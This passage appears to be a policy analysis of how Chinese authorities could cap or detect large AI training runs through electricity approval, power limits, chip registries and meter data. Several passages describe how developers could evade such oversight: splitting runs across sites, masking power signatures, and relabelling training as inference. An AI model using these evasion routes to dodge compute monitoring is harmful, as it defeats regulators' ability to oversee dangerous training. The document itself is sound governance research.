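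The discounts are also in tension with the central government's 2024 action plan, which calls for cleaning up the preferential electricity prices that regions had introduced on their own for energy-intensive industries. A province can argue that data centers aren't on the traditional list of those industries. Inner Mongolia has now used electricity prices both to discourage computing and to encourage it, taking a discount away from cryptocurrency miners in 2020 and reportedly giving one to users of Chinese chips in 2025.

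### Electricity policy in favor of AI

The 2024 action plan favors computing centers in the national AI program with green power, faster energy review and a secure energy supply. These projects must still comply with industrial policy and planning rules, and the plan sets no deadline for approvals.

Faster review is probably the least valuable of these. It could save a developer perhaps two or three of the four weeks that a simple review takes in Inner Mongolia. A promise of power is worth far more where the local substation is full and a new one would take years. Such a promise may also protect a project in a province close to its energy ceiling, just as nationally planned projects escaped the suspension of reviews in 2021.

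The plan also gives provinces ways to power new data centers without raising their total energy use. They can require a new project to offset its energy use with equal or greater cuts at old, inefficient data centers, and they can favor companies that close small sites to open a large one. Eastern and western regions can pair up so that an eastern city has its computing done in the west.

Beijing's plan for 2024 to 2027 applies the same idea to the city's old data centers. It offers owners either money for efficiency work or support for converting the site into an AI computing center, but not both. The grant is up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent (tce) saved. If the 10 MW site lowered its PUE from 1.5 to 1.35, it would save about 1 MW, or nearly 1,100 tce a year, and could receive up to 1.3 million yuan. The city also monitors, online, the energy use of sites with a PUE above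 1.35. The surcharge, the grant and the closer supervision therefore encourage owners of inefficient halls of ordinary servers to renovate, and the city offers conversion to AI computing as the alternative.

The energy that officials take from old computing tends to go to AI. Under the 2024 plan, inspectors must still look for cryptocurrency mining inside data centers, the one kind of computing they are instructed to stop.

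### Could the state do to AI what it did to mining?

The Chinese authorities could fairly clearly cut off power to a large AI site on the public grid. Sichuan took only days to shut down newly suspected cryptocurrency mines, and AI clusters are bigger, easier to find and harder to move. A site with its own power plant would take more effort, but the 2021 order to generators also covered special lines.

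Penalty electricity prices would put much less pressure on AI computing than on Bitcoin mining. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (about 14 yuan) and uses 1.56 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, it brings in about 9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That is more than five times what an efficient Bitcoin miner earned in early 2022. Guizhou's penalty price of 2 yuan would take less than a quarter of the H100's revenue. To stop a training run, officials would have to disconnect the data center or order it to close.

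I think the main obstacle to limiting AI training through electricity is Beijing's willingness to do it. Beijing was ready to destroy cryptocurrency mining, which it considered useless, and it enforced the ban by making local officials' energy scores depend on it. But when provinces hurt useful factories to meet an energy target, it reversed them within weeks. In 2026 Beijing's view of AI is much closer to its view of the factories, and AI is better protected. Local governments would also resist a limit, because they have spent money to attract AI data centers, and some of them hid mines that brought in far less.

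That could change if the central leadership came to see some training runs as dangerous. It would then have to issue an order contradicting the 2024 instruction to guarantee energy for national AI projects. The mining ban suggests that the central government could get the big sites switched off quickly, but that some operators would look for a remote province with surplus power and a sympathetic official.

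## Could electricity approval cap a large training run?

If the central government decided that some training runs were too dangerous to allow, it could try to enforce that decision through the offices that approve and supply electricity. They could refuse new sites, limit power to existing ones, or approve a site on condition that nobody trains a model above a certain size there. All of these require a way to estimate how much electricity a run of a given size would use.

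### How much electricity a training run needs

A run's electricity use follows from four numbers:

energy = FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per second per chip × power per chip × PUE

Dividing the run's total computation by a chip's useful speed gives the chip time the run needs. Useful speed is well below rated speed because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) multiplies chip time by the rental price of a chip-hour to estimate what training costs. Multiplying chip time by power per chip instead gives the electricity used. The power figure includes each chip's share of the rest of its server, and multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) adds cooling and other overheads.

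A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, would take about 80 million chip-hours on H100s running at 35% of their rated 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1 kW on average, and the site has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, each chip-hour takes 1.2 kWh and the run uses about 96 GWh. About 37,000 chips would finish it in 90 days, drawing 44 MW throughout.

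The earlier chip counts for the approval tiers were based on 1.56 kW per chip, with servers at full load and a PUE of 1.25. At that power, the same run would use 125 GWh and draw 58 MW. Servers probably average less than full load over a long run, so 1.2 kW per chip seems a better central estimate.

The numbers for Chinese chips are less certain. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 780 trillion operations per second and just under 1.5 kW at full load, including its share of the system's power. Chinese teams were still using this 2025 chip in 2026. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further training of a DeepSeek model on 128 of them. With the same 35% utilization, the same PUE and an average draw of 80% of full load, each chip-hour takes about 1.4 kWh, and the 10^26 run needs about 50% more electricity than on H100s.

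The table also covers 10^27 FLOP and 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The last column gives the office in Inner Mongolia that would review a site drawing that much power all year.

| Run (FLOP) | Chip | Chip-hours | Electricity | Power for 90 days | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | H100 | 8 million | 9.6 GWh | 4.4 MW | county |
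| 10^25 | Ascend 910C | 10 million | 14 GWh | 6.6 MW | city |
| 10^26 | H100 | 80 million | 96 GWh | 44 MW | region |
| 10^26 | Ascend 910C | 102 million | 143 GWh | 66 MW | region |
| 10^27 | H100 | 800 million | 960 GWh | 444 MW | NDRC or region |
| 10^27 | Ascend 910C | 1 billion | 1,430 GWh | 660 MW | NDRC or region |

The NDRC would review the two largest sites only if it counts data centers as a key sector. A training run alone uses much less energy than a full year of operation at the same power. On H100s, a 10^26 FLOP run would use about 11,800 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), just above the threshold for regional review, and a 10^25 FLOP run about 1,200 tce.

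The Chinese runs with published figures are smaller still. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours to train (quoted in *DeepResearchEval*, 2026). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same rated speed but slower links between chips. At 1.2 kWh per chip-hour, the training used about 3.3 GWh, or 410 tce, less than half the 1,000 tce at which review begins. Although the run lasted only about eight weeks, the 2,048-chip cluster would still have needed approval, because running it all year would use about 21 GWh, or 2,600 tce, enough to require county-level review.

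For 2026 models, the size of the run has to be estimated. The usual shortcut is to count six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this method and warns that the result is an estimate, not a measured total. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the reported chip-hours gives 33% of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, so the 35% assumed above looks reasonable for a well-run cluster.

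*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of its two models, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 9.3 GWh on H100-class chips or 14 GWh on the Ascend 910C. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, GLM-5, from the Beijing company Z.ai, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That would have taken about 6.6 GWh on H100s. These estimates exclude the later stages of training, which can be long.

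Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest Chinese open model of 2026, may have used far more training compute than V4-Pro. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) lists K3 at 2.8 trillion total parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro, but does not give its training compute.

Utilization is the least certain input to these estimates, except those for V3, which are based on reported chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s. At 15% instead of 35%, the energy figures calculated from FLOP would be 2.3 times as high, and V4-Pro would have used about 22 GWh. That is a quarter of what the 10 MW site from the earlier sections uses in a year. The rest of this section uses 35%.

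### Refusing new sites

Officials have the most influence before construction, when the company has spent little and can't use its chips to bargain. Refusing approval is also simple, since reviewers could reject every data center above a certain size without reading a meter or knowing anything about AI. With a ceiling of 200 MW per site, a 90-day run on H100s at a single site couldn't exceed about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The NDRC could apply such a ceiling across the country if it added data centers to its list of key sectors.

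But the rule would affect much more than training. A review opinion covers a building and its annual energy use, and a building that could hold a 10^27 run could also serve a chatbot to millions of people. Chinese companies need that capacity to serve users. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes how Moonshot neared its server limit and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity. A ceiling on new sites would make such shortages more common. Officials could exempt sites meant for inference, but then they would rely on the company's description of its plans.

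Refusing approval also does not affect existing computing capacity. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs chips with a combined rated speed of about 37 EFLOPS. China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing in March 2026, so one such run would use about 2% of it. A 10^27 run would use about a fifth, and no single company is likely to control that much in one place. A freeze on new sites would therefore come too late to prevent runs of 10^26 FLOP but might still matter for runs ten times larger.

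Existing sites can also increase their electricity use up to the limit already approved. If they do so by replacing old servers with AI servers, officials should get another chance to refuse, but only if they find out about the replacement.

A company could also spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Five thousand H100s draw about 6 MW, which in Inner Mongolia means a review by the city. Eight such sites would have 40,000 chips, enough for a 10^26 run in about 83 days if the links between sites caused no delay. But data moves far more slowly between cities than inside a building. If this reduced the chips' useful speed by a fifth, the run would take 104 days and use 120 GWh instead of 96, which would annoy a company but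 hardly deter it.

Inner Mongolia's ban on splitting projects wouldn't clearly apply to eight data centers in eight cities, each with its own grid connection and customers, because they would look like eight separate projects. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few large data centers without restrictions, but expect developers to start hiding the runs and spreading them across sites once an agreement bans them. Today's concentration of training in large data centers is therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave under a cap.

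A refusal policy could cover somewhat smaller sites if a higher level of government reviewed them. Inner Mongolia already bars counties from reviewing projects that the government classes as high in energy use and emissions. If that class included AI data centers, the city rather than the county would review a 4.4 MW site, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days. However, the city might want the investment just as much as the county does.

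### Limiting a site's power

A power limit applies whatever the chips are doing, so it doesn't depend on what the company says they are doing. It also works better than an annual energy allowance. The 10 MW site could use up a year's allowance in 90 days by drawing 40 MW, enough for a run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. Limited to 10 MW, the site could run about 8,300 H100s, which would need 40 days for a 10^25 FLOP run and 400 days for a 10^26 FLOP run.

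A 400-day training run is possible, but few developers would want to wait that long. By the end, competitors would have newer chips and better methods, and the model would be out of date. A power limit therefore slows a run and makes it less attractive, but it doesn't cap the total compute, because a patient developer can keep training.

A regulator that wants to limit FLOP will find it difficult to choose the right number of megawatts, because it has to guess how efficiently the company will use its electricity. Over a year, the 10 MW site could do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization but only about 4 × 10^25 at 15%. Denain and Wu use a rated speed about 50% higher for a model trained in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarser number format. At that speed and 35% utilization, the site could reach 1.4 × 10^26. The same meter reading could therefore come from runs that differ in size by a factor of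 more than three, even if the regulator knows exactly which chips the site has.

A fixed power limit would also restrict computing less over time if chips keep improving. Leading AI chips have recently done about 40% more work per kilowatt-hour each year. At that rate, a site could do about twice as much computing on the same power after two years of upgrades. To hold computing constant, officials would have to halve the limit every two years, even though the company that built the site expected to use its full connection for a decade or more.

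Better training methods have the same effect, and a limit on FLOP would miss those as well. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. Yet in DeepSeek's internal evaluations, the basic version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2, a later model built on V3, on most benchmarks. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as the company's previous model. If that is right, a model that would have taken 100 GWh to train by the old methods would now take 40 GWh. These are the companies' own comparisons, but it is not disputed that training is becoming more efficient.

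A power limit might stop someone from building a powerful model from scratch, but it can't stop others from modifying a public one, because that can take too little power for any limit to affect. *SLAI T-Rex* describes further training of V4-Flash, a model DeepSeek released for anyone to download, on 128 Ascend 910C chips. At 1.4 kW each, those chips draw about 180 kW, roughly a fifth of the level at which energy review begins.

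A company under a power limit could also choose which computing to cut. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and development computing, and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If electricity use were proportional to spending, a company whose final run used 10 GWh would use 44 to 81 GWh in total on research computing. The real total is probably lower, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, a company that lost half its power could postpone experiments and finish the run, though it would then have fewer tested ideas for its next model. A power limit would therefore slow a company's research over several years more reliably than it would stop a single run.

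A power limit also conflicts with Beijing's policy of encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. The Ascend 910C needs about 50% more electricity than the H100 for the same run, so a site that uses it can do only two-thirds as much computing on the same power. The limit would therefore be tightest for companies that had bought Chinese chips. Creative Strategies argues that China will accept higher power use and lower performance per chip in return for control over its supply. Officials who think that way would be unlikely to choose a limit that favors companies using foreign chips. They could set separate limits for each type of chip, but they would then have to regulate chips as well as electricity.

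### Approving a site on condition that nobody runs large training there

A condition on use would target training directly. The company could state in its energy report the largest training run it intended to carry out, in FLOP, and promise to seek approval again before exceeding it. Existing rules would give this statement some force. In Inner Mongolia, the company must promise in writing that its report is true. If it gained approval with false material, the reviewer revokes the review opinion. The site then counts as unapproved, and officials can order it to stop operating, which is a harsher sanction than the order to correct an overrun of more than 10%.

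Governments and utilities have also tied electricity to what computers are used for. In 2022, Shanghai made data center operators pledge that they and their customers would not mine cryptocurrency. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, Canada, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining, with different charges for customers who get a connection for another purpose and then start mining.

But a pledge about training is much harder to check than one about mining, because the same servers do both training and inference. An operator can switch a cluster from one to the other by changing its software, without rewiring it. The two also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard later stage of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for this stage.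 Companies also use finished models to write training data for new ones. A company that promised to do "only inference" could do both of these and argue that it had kept its promise.

Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use if a government were running them and trying to hide something. A Chinese company facing its own regulators would be less able to hide its activity, but it would still have a strong incentive to disguise a valuable run. To enforce the pledge properly, inspectors would need the cluster's job records or someone permanently on site, and energy inspectors have neither the access nor the training for that.

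Inspectors might have more success with a condition on the equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that chips must exchange during a large training run. Each group could still hold a very large model. Kimi K3's parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and a group of 128 Ascend 910C chips has about 16 terabytes of fast memory. An inspector could check the wiring much as inspectors now check meters. But a company that accepted the condition would permanently give up large-scale training at that site, and most would refuse unless they had no other way to get power.

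### What law would support such a condition?

Current law doesn't seem to give regulators a direct basis for capping a training run through electricity approval, because energy review covers only energy and carbon. An efficient, wind-powered data center would pass even if its operator planned a run of 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the model being trained.

The NDRC probably couldn't cap training runs by adding a FLOP limit to Order No. 31. Inner Mongolia's rules list the Administrative Licensing Law as one of their legal bases. Under that law, a ministry may specify the conditions for an existing permit, but it may not add conditions that conflict with the law the permit is based on, and it may not create a new permit by itself. Energy review is based on the Energy Conservation Law, which bars projects that fail mandatory energy standards, and a FLOP limit isn't an energy standard. The State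 Council could create a permit for large training runs through a regulation or decision, and the national legislature could create one by passing a new law.

It would be easier for Beijing to use its catalogue of industries. In 2021 it added cryptocurrency mining to the catalogue's list of industries to be eliminated. The NDRC could add data centers built for training above a certain size to the catalogue's restricted category. This would affect their electricity approval in two ways without any change to the energy criteria. Grid companies may postpone applications from restricted types of projects. And when Inner Mongolia sends a project to the NDRC for review, its rules require a joint assessment by its departments that covers industrial policy as well as energy and the environment. The catalogue has always classified investments by type, so classifying them by the size of a computing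 job would be new. But the mining ban shows that officials will use the catalogue in new ways when the leadership wants them to.

Someone would also have to decide which runs are dangerous, and energy reviewers aren't equipped for that. The most obvious candidate is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which registers generative AI services and reviews their security before they open to the public. But its 2023 measures exclude models that a company develops and doesn't offer to the public, so it doesn't approve training. MIIT is another candidate, because it already asks data centers on its inspection form whether they do AI training. Inner Mongolia's rules allow a reviewer to consult other bodies about a project, so either agency could comment on an application now. However, the reviewer has only 12 working days to decide in a simple case, which leaves little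 time to assess a model that hasn't been trained yet.

A workable arrangement would probably leave the judgment to an AI regulator, and the energy reviewer would only ask for the regulator's certificate. Xinjiang's draft rules would link grid connections to energy review in the same way. The State Council would also have to define a switch to large-scale training as a major change to a project. Otherwise a company could win approval for an inference site and start training there the next year.

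The 2025 article on frontier regulation mentions China among the places where someone has proposed a frontier AI bill. It argues that rules based on training compute burden few companies, because only a handful can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. The certificate is practical for the same reason, since an AI regulator would have few applications to judge. But it doesn't help with sites that have no specific run planned when the company applies, which is probably the normal case.

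A general limit on electricity has a sounder legal basis than a limit on training. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues on environmental grounds for tying approval of data center expansions to caps on total electricity use. It adds that when power is short, facilities shouldn't treat all computing as equally necessary. Dual control already allows Chinese officials to tie approvals to such caps, and rationing plans rank users in a similar way. Officials could therefore slow AI training in the name of saving energy, without any new law. As with refusing sites, the drawback is that a cap on total electricity would also hold back inference and everything else the data centers do.

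### Electricity as a second check on chips

Most proposals for limiting large training runs start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to do so: large collections of chips are detectable, a government can keep people from using them, their computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the chips.

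Electricity does well on the first two tests, whether its use can be detected and whether its supply can be cut off. A 44 MW site is hard to miss, and a grid company can cut off its power unless the site is off-grid. Electricity does worse on measurement, because kilowatt-hours convert only roughly into FLOP. It fails completely on the last test, concentrated supply, because anyone with money and land can put up solar panels or buy a diesel generator. By contrast, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

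Chip limits also work better than electricity limits when the permitted size of a training run falls. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking individual chips from the factory works at any threshold, at least in principle, because it doesn't depend on detecting large buildings. An electricity limit set at 10^25 FLOP would have to cover sites of 4 or 5 MW, of which China has a great many, whereas one set at 10^27 FLOP would cover a few enormous sites.

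Beijing could require Huawei and other domestic makers to register every AI chip they sell, but the register would miss smuggled chips because their owners wouldn't declare them. Those chips still need about as much power as registered ones. A data center that declared 5,000 H100s should draw around 6 MW. If it drew 20 MW, officials would know to inspect it, whatever the register listed.

The case for electricity as a second check comes mainly from people who study how to verify AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found power monitoring in five of them, always alongside other measures. They also see a use for power at the last stage of enforcement, when a regulator that has gathered chips into known sites can shut down every chip at a site from a single point, even if the software controls have failed. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center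 could account for its chips' hours to show that too few were left over for a banned run. Electricity is useful for this accounting because it sets an upper limit on those hours that doesn't depend on the company's records.

That upper limit is useful even though the conversion from kilowatt-hours to FLOP is rough. Suppose a site with H100s used 20 GWh in a year. Even if every chip had run at its full rated 16-bit speed the whole time, which never happens, the site would have done about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it can't have completed a 10^26 FLOP run by itself. Officials could use annual electricity bills to rule out most of the country's data centers this way, without asking what anyone was computing, and send inspectors only to the rest.

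## What can Chinese authorities learn from electricity data about what a data center is doing?

If an electricity bill can't rule out a data center, officials would need to know whether its chips are training a model. They now collect records designed for other purposes, which show how much power a site uses and, in some cases, how steadily. Readings taken every second or so at each rack might distinguish training from inference, but they normally stay with the operator.

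### Electricity records officials already have

| Record | Who holds it | How often | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | grid company | typically every 15 minutes for large users | whole site |
| Online monitoring of large energy users | city and provincial authorities | automatic | site, its main units, some large equipment |
| Follow-up to energy review | energy-saving departments | periodic | approved project |
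| PUE inspection file | local industry department, with a summary for MIIT | at inspection, with monthly figures | all IT equipment together |
| Computing registry and monitoring | MIIT and provincial bodies | surveys, due to become automatic by the end of 2026 | data center, with chip and rack counts |
| Operator's own sensors | operator | often every few seconds | rack, server or chip |

Apart from the data center, the grid company has the most frequent readings of the site's electricity use. It collects one every 15 minutes, or 96 a day and 2,880 in a 30-day month. Each reading is a total for the servers, the cooling and everything else behind the meter.

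A second set of meters feeds an online monitoring system for large energy users. The NDRC's 2018 measures cover any company that uses at least 10,000 tce a year and let authorities add companies above 5,000 tce. The 10 MW site from the earlier sections would just qualify, at about 10,800 tce. But the measures count energy by legal entity, so a company's total may combine several data centers.

Shanghai shows how detailed such a system can be. Under subsidy rules that three city departments issued in February 2023, a data center can get money for connecting its meters if it includes all meters at the site boundary, 95% of those on its main internal units and 80% of those on major equipment. The national metering standard requires equipment-level meters only on machines of 100 kW or more. A server with eight H100s draws about a tenth of that, so equipment-level meters mostly cover chillers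 and power-supply equipment. That may change, because some training racks now draw more than 100 kW each, according to *AI-Enabled Energy-Efficiency Optimization for Computing Infrastructure* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

In 2022 Shanghai's market regulator, 上海市市场监督管理局 (2022), told its district offices to report large users that failed to upload their data to the system, so that energy officials could order a correction or impose a penalty. Other provinces run their own versions, including Shaanxi, whose data-collection guide dates from 2020.

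Energy reviewers have a separate record of what each project was allowed to use. Inner Mongolia's rules require energy-saving departments to enter approved projects on a regional platform and periodically collect the actual energy use, efficiency and emissions of those in operation. Cities then pass the figures to the regional development and reform commission. Officials can compare actual with approved use to find sites that have exceeded their approved level by more than 10%. They can also see when a half-empty site's use suddenly doubles but stays within its allowance, though the rules give them no reason to act on it.

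The PUE inspection described earlier has less frequent figures but much more context. Besides monthly electricity use and the stated type of work, MIIT's inspection handbook asks the operator for:

- a floor plan and a diagram of the power system
- the substations that supply the site and the capacity of its transformers
- the number of racks that are installed and the number actually running
- the cooling method, including the share of racks with liquid cooling
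- the business model, such as renting out racks, selling computing or serving the owner's own needs

A site full of liquid-cooled GPU servers that serves only its owner is much more likely to be doing large-scale training than a site that rents racks to banks. Each province must send MIIT a table of the main answers from its inspections, with one row per data center listing its annual electricity use, server types and stated type of work. If provinces fill it in as instructed, the ministry already has a list of inspected sites that report doing AI training. The monthly electricity figures are in the individual inspection reports, which go to the local department.

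### The national scheme for monitoring computing

China also counts its computing capacity separately from its electricity use, to find idle chips and match them with customers. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for monitoring how full data centers were and for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where fewer than half the racks were in use. It also called for platforms that could send computing jobs to whichever center had room.

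In January 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed on an MIIT instruction to register every computing center above 100 standard racks on a national website, the China Computing Platform. One hundred standard racks hold 250 kW of equipment, enough for fewer than 200 H100s, so the register covers much smaller sites than energy review does.

A few months later the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ran a national census of computing centers. Shanghai's notice covers centers built, under construction or planned as of the end of March 2025. Operators had to report the number of chips, the share made in China, the number of racks, the occupancy rate and the design PUE. They normally couldn't change an answer after submitting it, and the city planned to trace bad data to whoever supplied it.

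The chip count is the most useful of these for interpreting meter readings. A site that uses 8 GWh a month could have ten thousand busy chips or twenty thousand that are idle much of the time. With the census, an official can tell which is more likely. But the count is from March 2025 and is out of date, because China's AI capacity more than doubled in nine months.

MIIT is automating its data collection. State television reported in January 2026 that the ministry wants automatic monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at key computing companies by the end of the year. It is connecting the provinces and companies to the China Computing Platform in two groups and adding checks on data quality. The stated purpose is to match supply and demand better, and the report doesn't mention electricity or training. Chongqing's June 2026 plan also requires automatic collection and reporting,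 and connects the city's platform to a national trial of monitoring and dispatch.

Dispatch platforms could provide more information than a register because they handle computing jobs. Xiamen's November 2025 platform manual has computing centers report basic and business indicators every day. Shanghai's 2026 call for suppliers requires those that join its platform to report the type and scale of their resources. The construction plan for the national computing nodes is the most ambitious, with a safety-monitoring system that would collect business information in real time from data centers, platforms and applications.

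If a company rented a large cluster through one of these platforms, the platform's managers would probably notice. Chongqing aims to have 50,000 PFLOPS of AI computing available for dispatch by the end of 2026. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 PFLOPS of rated speed, nearly three quarters of that target.

But a company with its own chips does not need to rent. Under its plan to link computing centers, MIIT aims to connect the "public computing" of leading companies by 2026 and most of the country's public computing by 2028. Public computing most likely means capacity offered to outside customers, which would leave out the clusters that AI developers keep for themselves. The largest training runs are likely to be on those clusters. Officials would have chip counts for them from the register and electricity use from the meter, but no information about the jobs.

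### Why training and inference use power differently

In a training run, each chip works on part of the same step. The chips calculate how the model's parameters should change, exchange their results, and wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next step. They use more power while calculating than while waiting, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together, often every few seconds. The chips also stop together when a fault interrupts the run. Apart from these dips, the load stays high day and night for weeks, because idle chips are expensive and the developer wants the model finished.

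Inference servers handle separate requests. A chip draws a lot of power while it processes a user's prompt and usually less while it writes the answer. Because the requests arrive at different times, most of these peaks average out across a large site, but the site still draws more power during the day, when users send the most requests.

Measurements support this, though most come from American equipment. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif et al., 2024) reports that one server with eight H100s drew a peak of about 8.4 kW while training an image classifier and a language model. That was 18% below the manufacturer's figure of 10.2 kW, even with the chips almost fully busy.

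*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel et al., 2024) compared the power draw of training and inference clusters at Microsoft. Training clusters' draw could swing by more than a third of their provisioned power within two seconds, while inference clusters' draw changed by less than a tenth. In the paper's tests on single servers with A100 chips, the size of the dip in power between training steps depended heavily on the model.

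Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same effect at a larger scale. Meta trained its biggest model on about 16,000 H100s and reported that the data center's power draw changed suddenly by tens of megawatts when the chips waited or restarted together. The servers in a cluster of that size draw about 21 MW, so these swings involve much of its load. For a gigawatt-scale site, Zhao and colleagues estimate a swing of 10 MW, or only 1%. Some of the difference may arise because a very large site usually runs many jobs at once, and their swings partly cancel.

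### Recognizing a job from its power use

Researchers have had some success identifying programs from power readings alone. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert measured the power drawn by a rack of research computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmark programs. Their method identified whether a particular program was running with precision and recall of up to 95%, even with other activity in the background. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of actual runs that are detected.

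Karimi and colleagues (2024) later studied a much bigger machine, the American supercomputer Summit. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, they grouped more than 60,000 jobs by how their power use changed over time, then trained a classifier to decide whether a new job belonged to a known group.

Copos and Peisert had recordings of the programs they were looking for, and Karimi and colleagues knew which parts of the machine each job used. An energy official in Ningxia wouldn't have either kind of information. Neither team tried to determine whether a commercial AI cluster was training or serving a model, and both machines belonged to research laboratories whose staff had no reason to hide anything.

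The readings available to an official are also much coarser. Suppose a cluster repeatedly draws 10 MW for four seconds and then 6 MW for one second, for an average of 9.2 MW. To follow this five-second cycle, a meter has to take readings less than 2.5 seconds apart. A 15-minute reading averages 180 complete cycles, so it is 9.2 MW every time. Even if the cycles and readings didn't line up, the result would change by less than 4 kW, or 0.04%. The 4 MW swing, which was the clearest sign of training, doesn't show up in the data.

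So a classifier that works on one-second data can't be expected to work on a grid company's data. It could still use slower patterns, such as the difference between daytime and nighttime power use, but many kinds of work share those patterns.

Differences between data centers make the problem harder. Chen and colleagues report that data centers vary in how often they take readings, how precise the readings are and where they place sensors, and that labeled examples are scarce. They also describe models that do well in the laboratory but badly in real operation. Those models were mostly built to save energy, with the operator's cooperation, so a regulator's classifier would probably have at least as much trouble. Temporary access to the developer's code would be much more intrusive than a meter reading, but Scher and Thiergart suggest it would help, since inspectors could then record what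 known jobs look like on the actual machines.

### When the pattern is blurred or missing

Many Chinese data centers rent space to several customers, and the grid meter measures only their combined load. If a site's ordinary tenants use between 10 MW at night and 14 MW in the afternoon, and another tenant starts a training run that draws a steady 6 MW, the site's load will range from 16 to 20 MW, which still looks like a commercial data center. The grid company could notice the sudden 6 MW increase, but a new tenant of any kind would cause one. Only the data center's internal meters can show which customer is responsible.

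Cooling can make a data center's power use rise and fall each day as if it followed user demand. If a cluster's servers draw a constant 10 MW while its cooling draws 2 MW at night and 4 MW on a hot afternoon, the site meter reads 12 MW at night and 14 MW in the afternoon. Meters on the IT equipment exclude cooling, but the inspection handbook calls for only their monthly totals.

The batteries and software that keep a training cluster from disturbing the grid also remove the fast swings from its power readings. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which Tsinghua University and Alibaba Cloud used adjustable power caps on a large GPU cluster to balance energy use against training speed. These measures protect equipment and save money, but they also make training harder to recognize from outside the building. They have little effect on monthly electricity use, and the load still stays high for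 weeks.

Some of the work that goes into training a model is itself inference, which also makes power readings harder to interpret. When chips generate answers for reinforcement learning, or use a finished model to write training data, their power use should resemble that of serving users, except that it can continue all night because no users are involved. Even with a perfect classifier, whether these jobs were labeled as training would depend on how the regulator defined it.

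An operator that wanted to mislead officials could also disguise its pattern of power use.

Authorities cannot tell from electricity data what a model was trained on, what it can do or what it is intended for. A weather model and a language model of the same size can use power in similar ways, and so can a routine chatbot and one that would help someone build a weapon.

### What officials could establish about a site with 10,000 chips

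At an average IT load of 1 kW per chip, a site with 10,000 declared H100s and a PUE of 1.2 draws 12 MW and uses about 8.6 GWh in a 30-day month. An official's conclusions about the site depend on which readings are available.

From the monthly bill and the declared number of chips, the official can calculate that each chip used about 1.2 kWh per hour, including cooling, so nearly all of them must have been working most of the time. A bill of 3 GWh would mean that most were idle or switched off. At full load the site should use no more than about 10.8 GWh in a month, so a bill well above that would suggest undeclared equipment.

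Estimating the amount of computing from the electricity bill is less precise. At the earlier estimate of 96 GWh for 10^26 FLOP, the month's 8.6 GWh could have powered about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training. It could equally have powered a month of responding to customers' queries.

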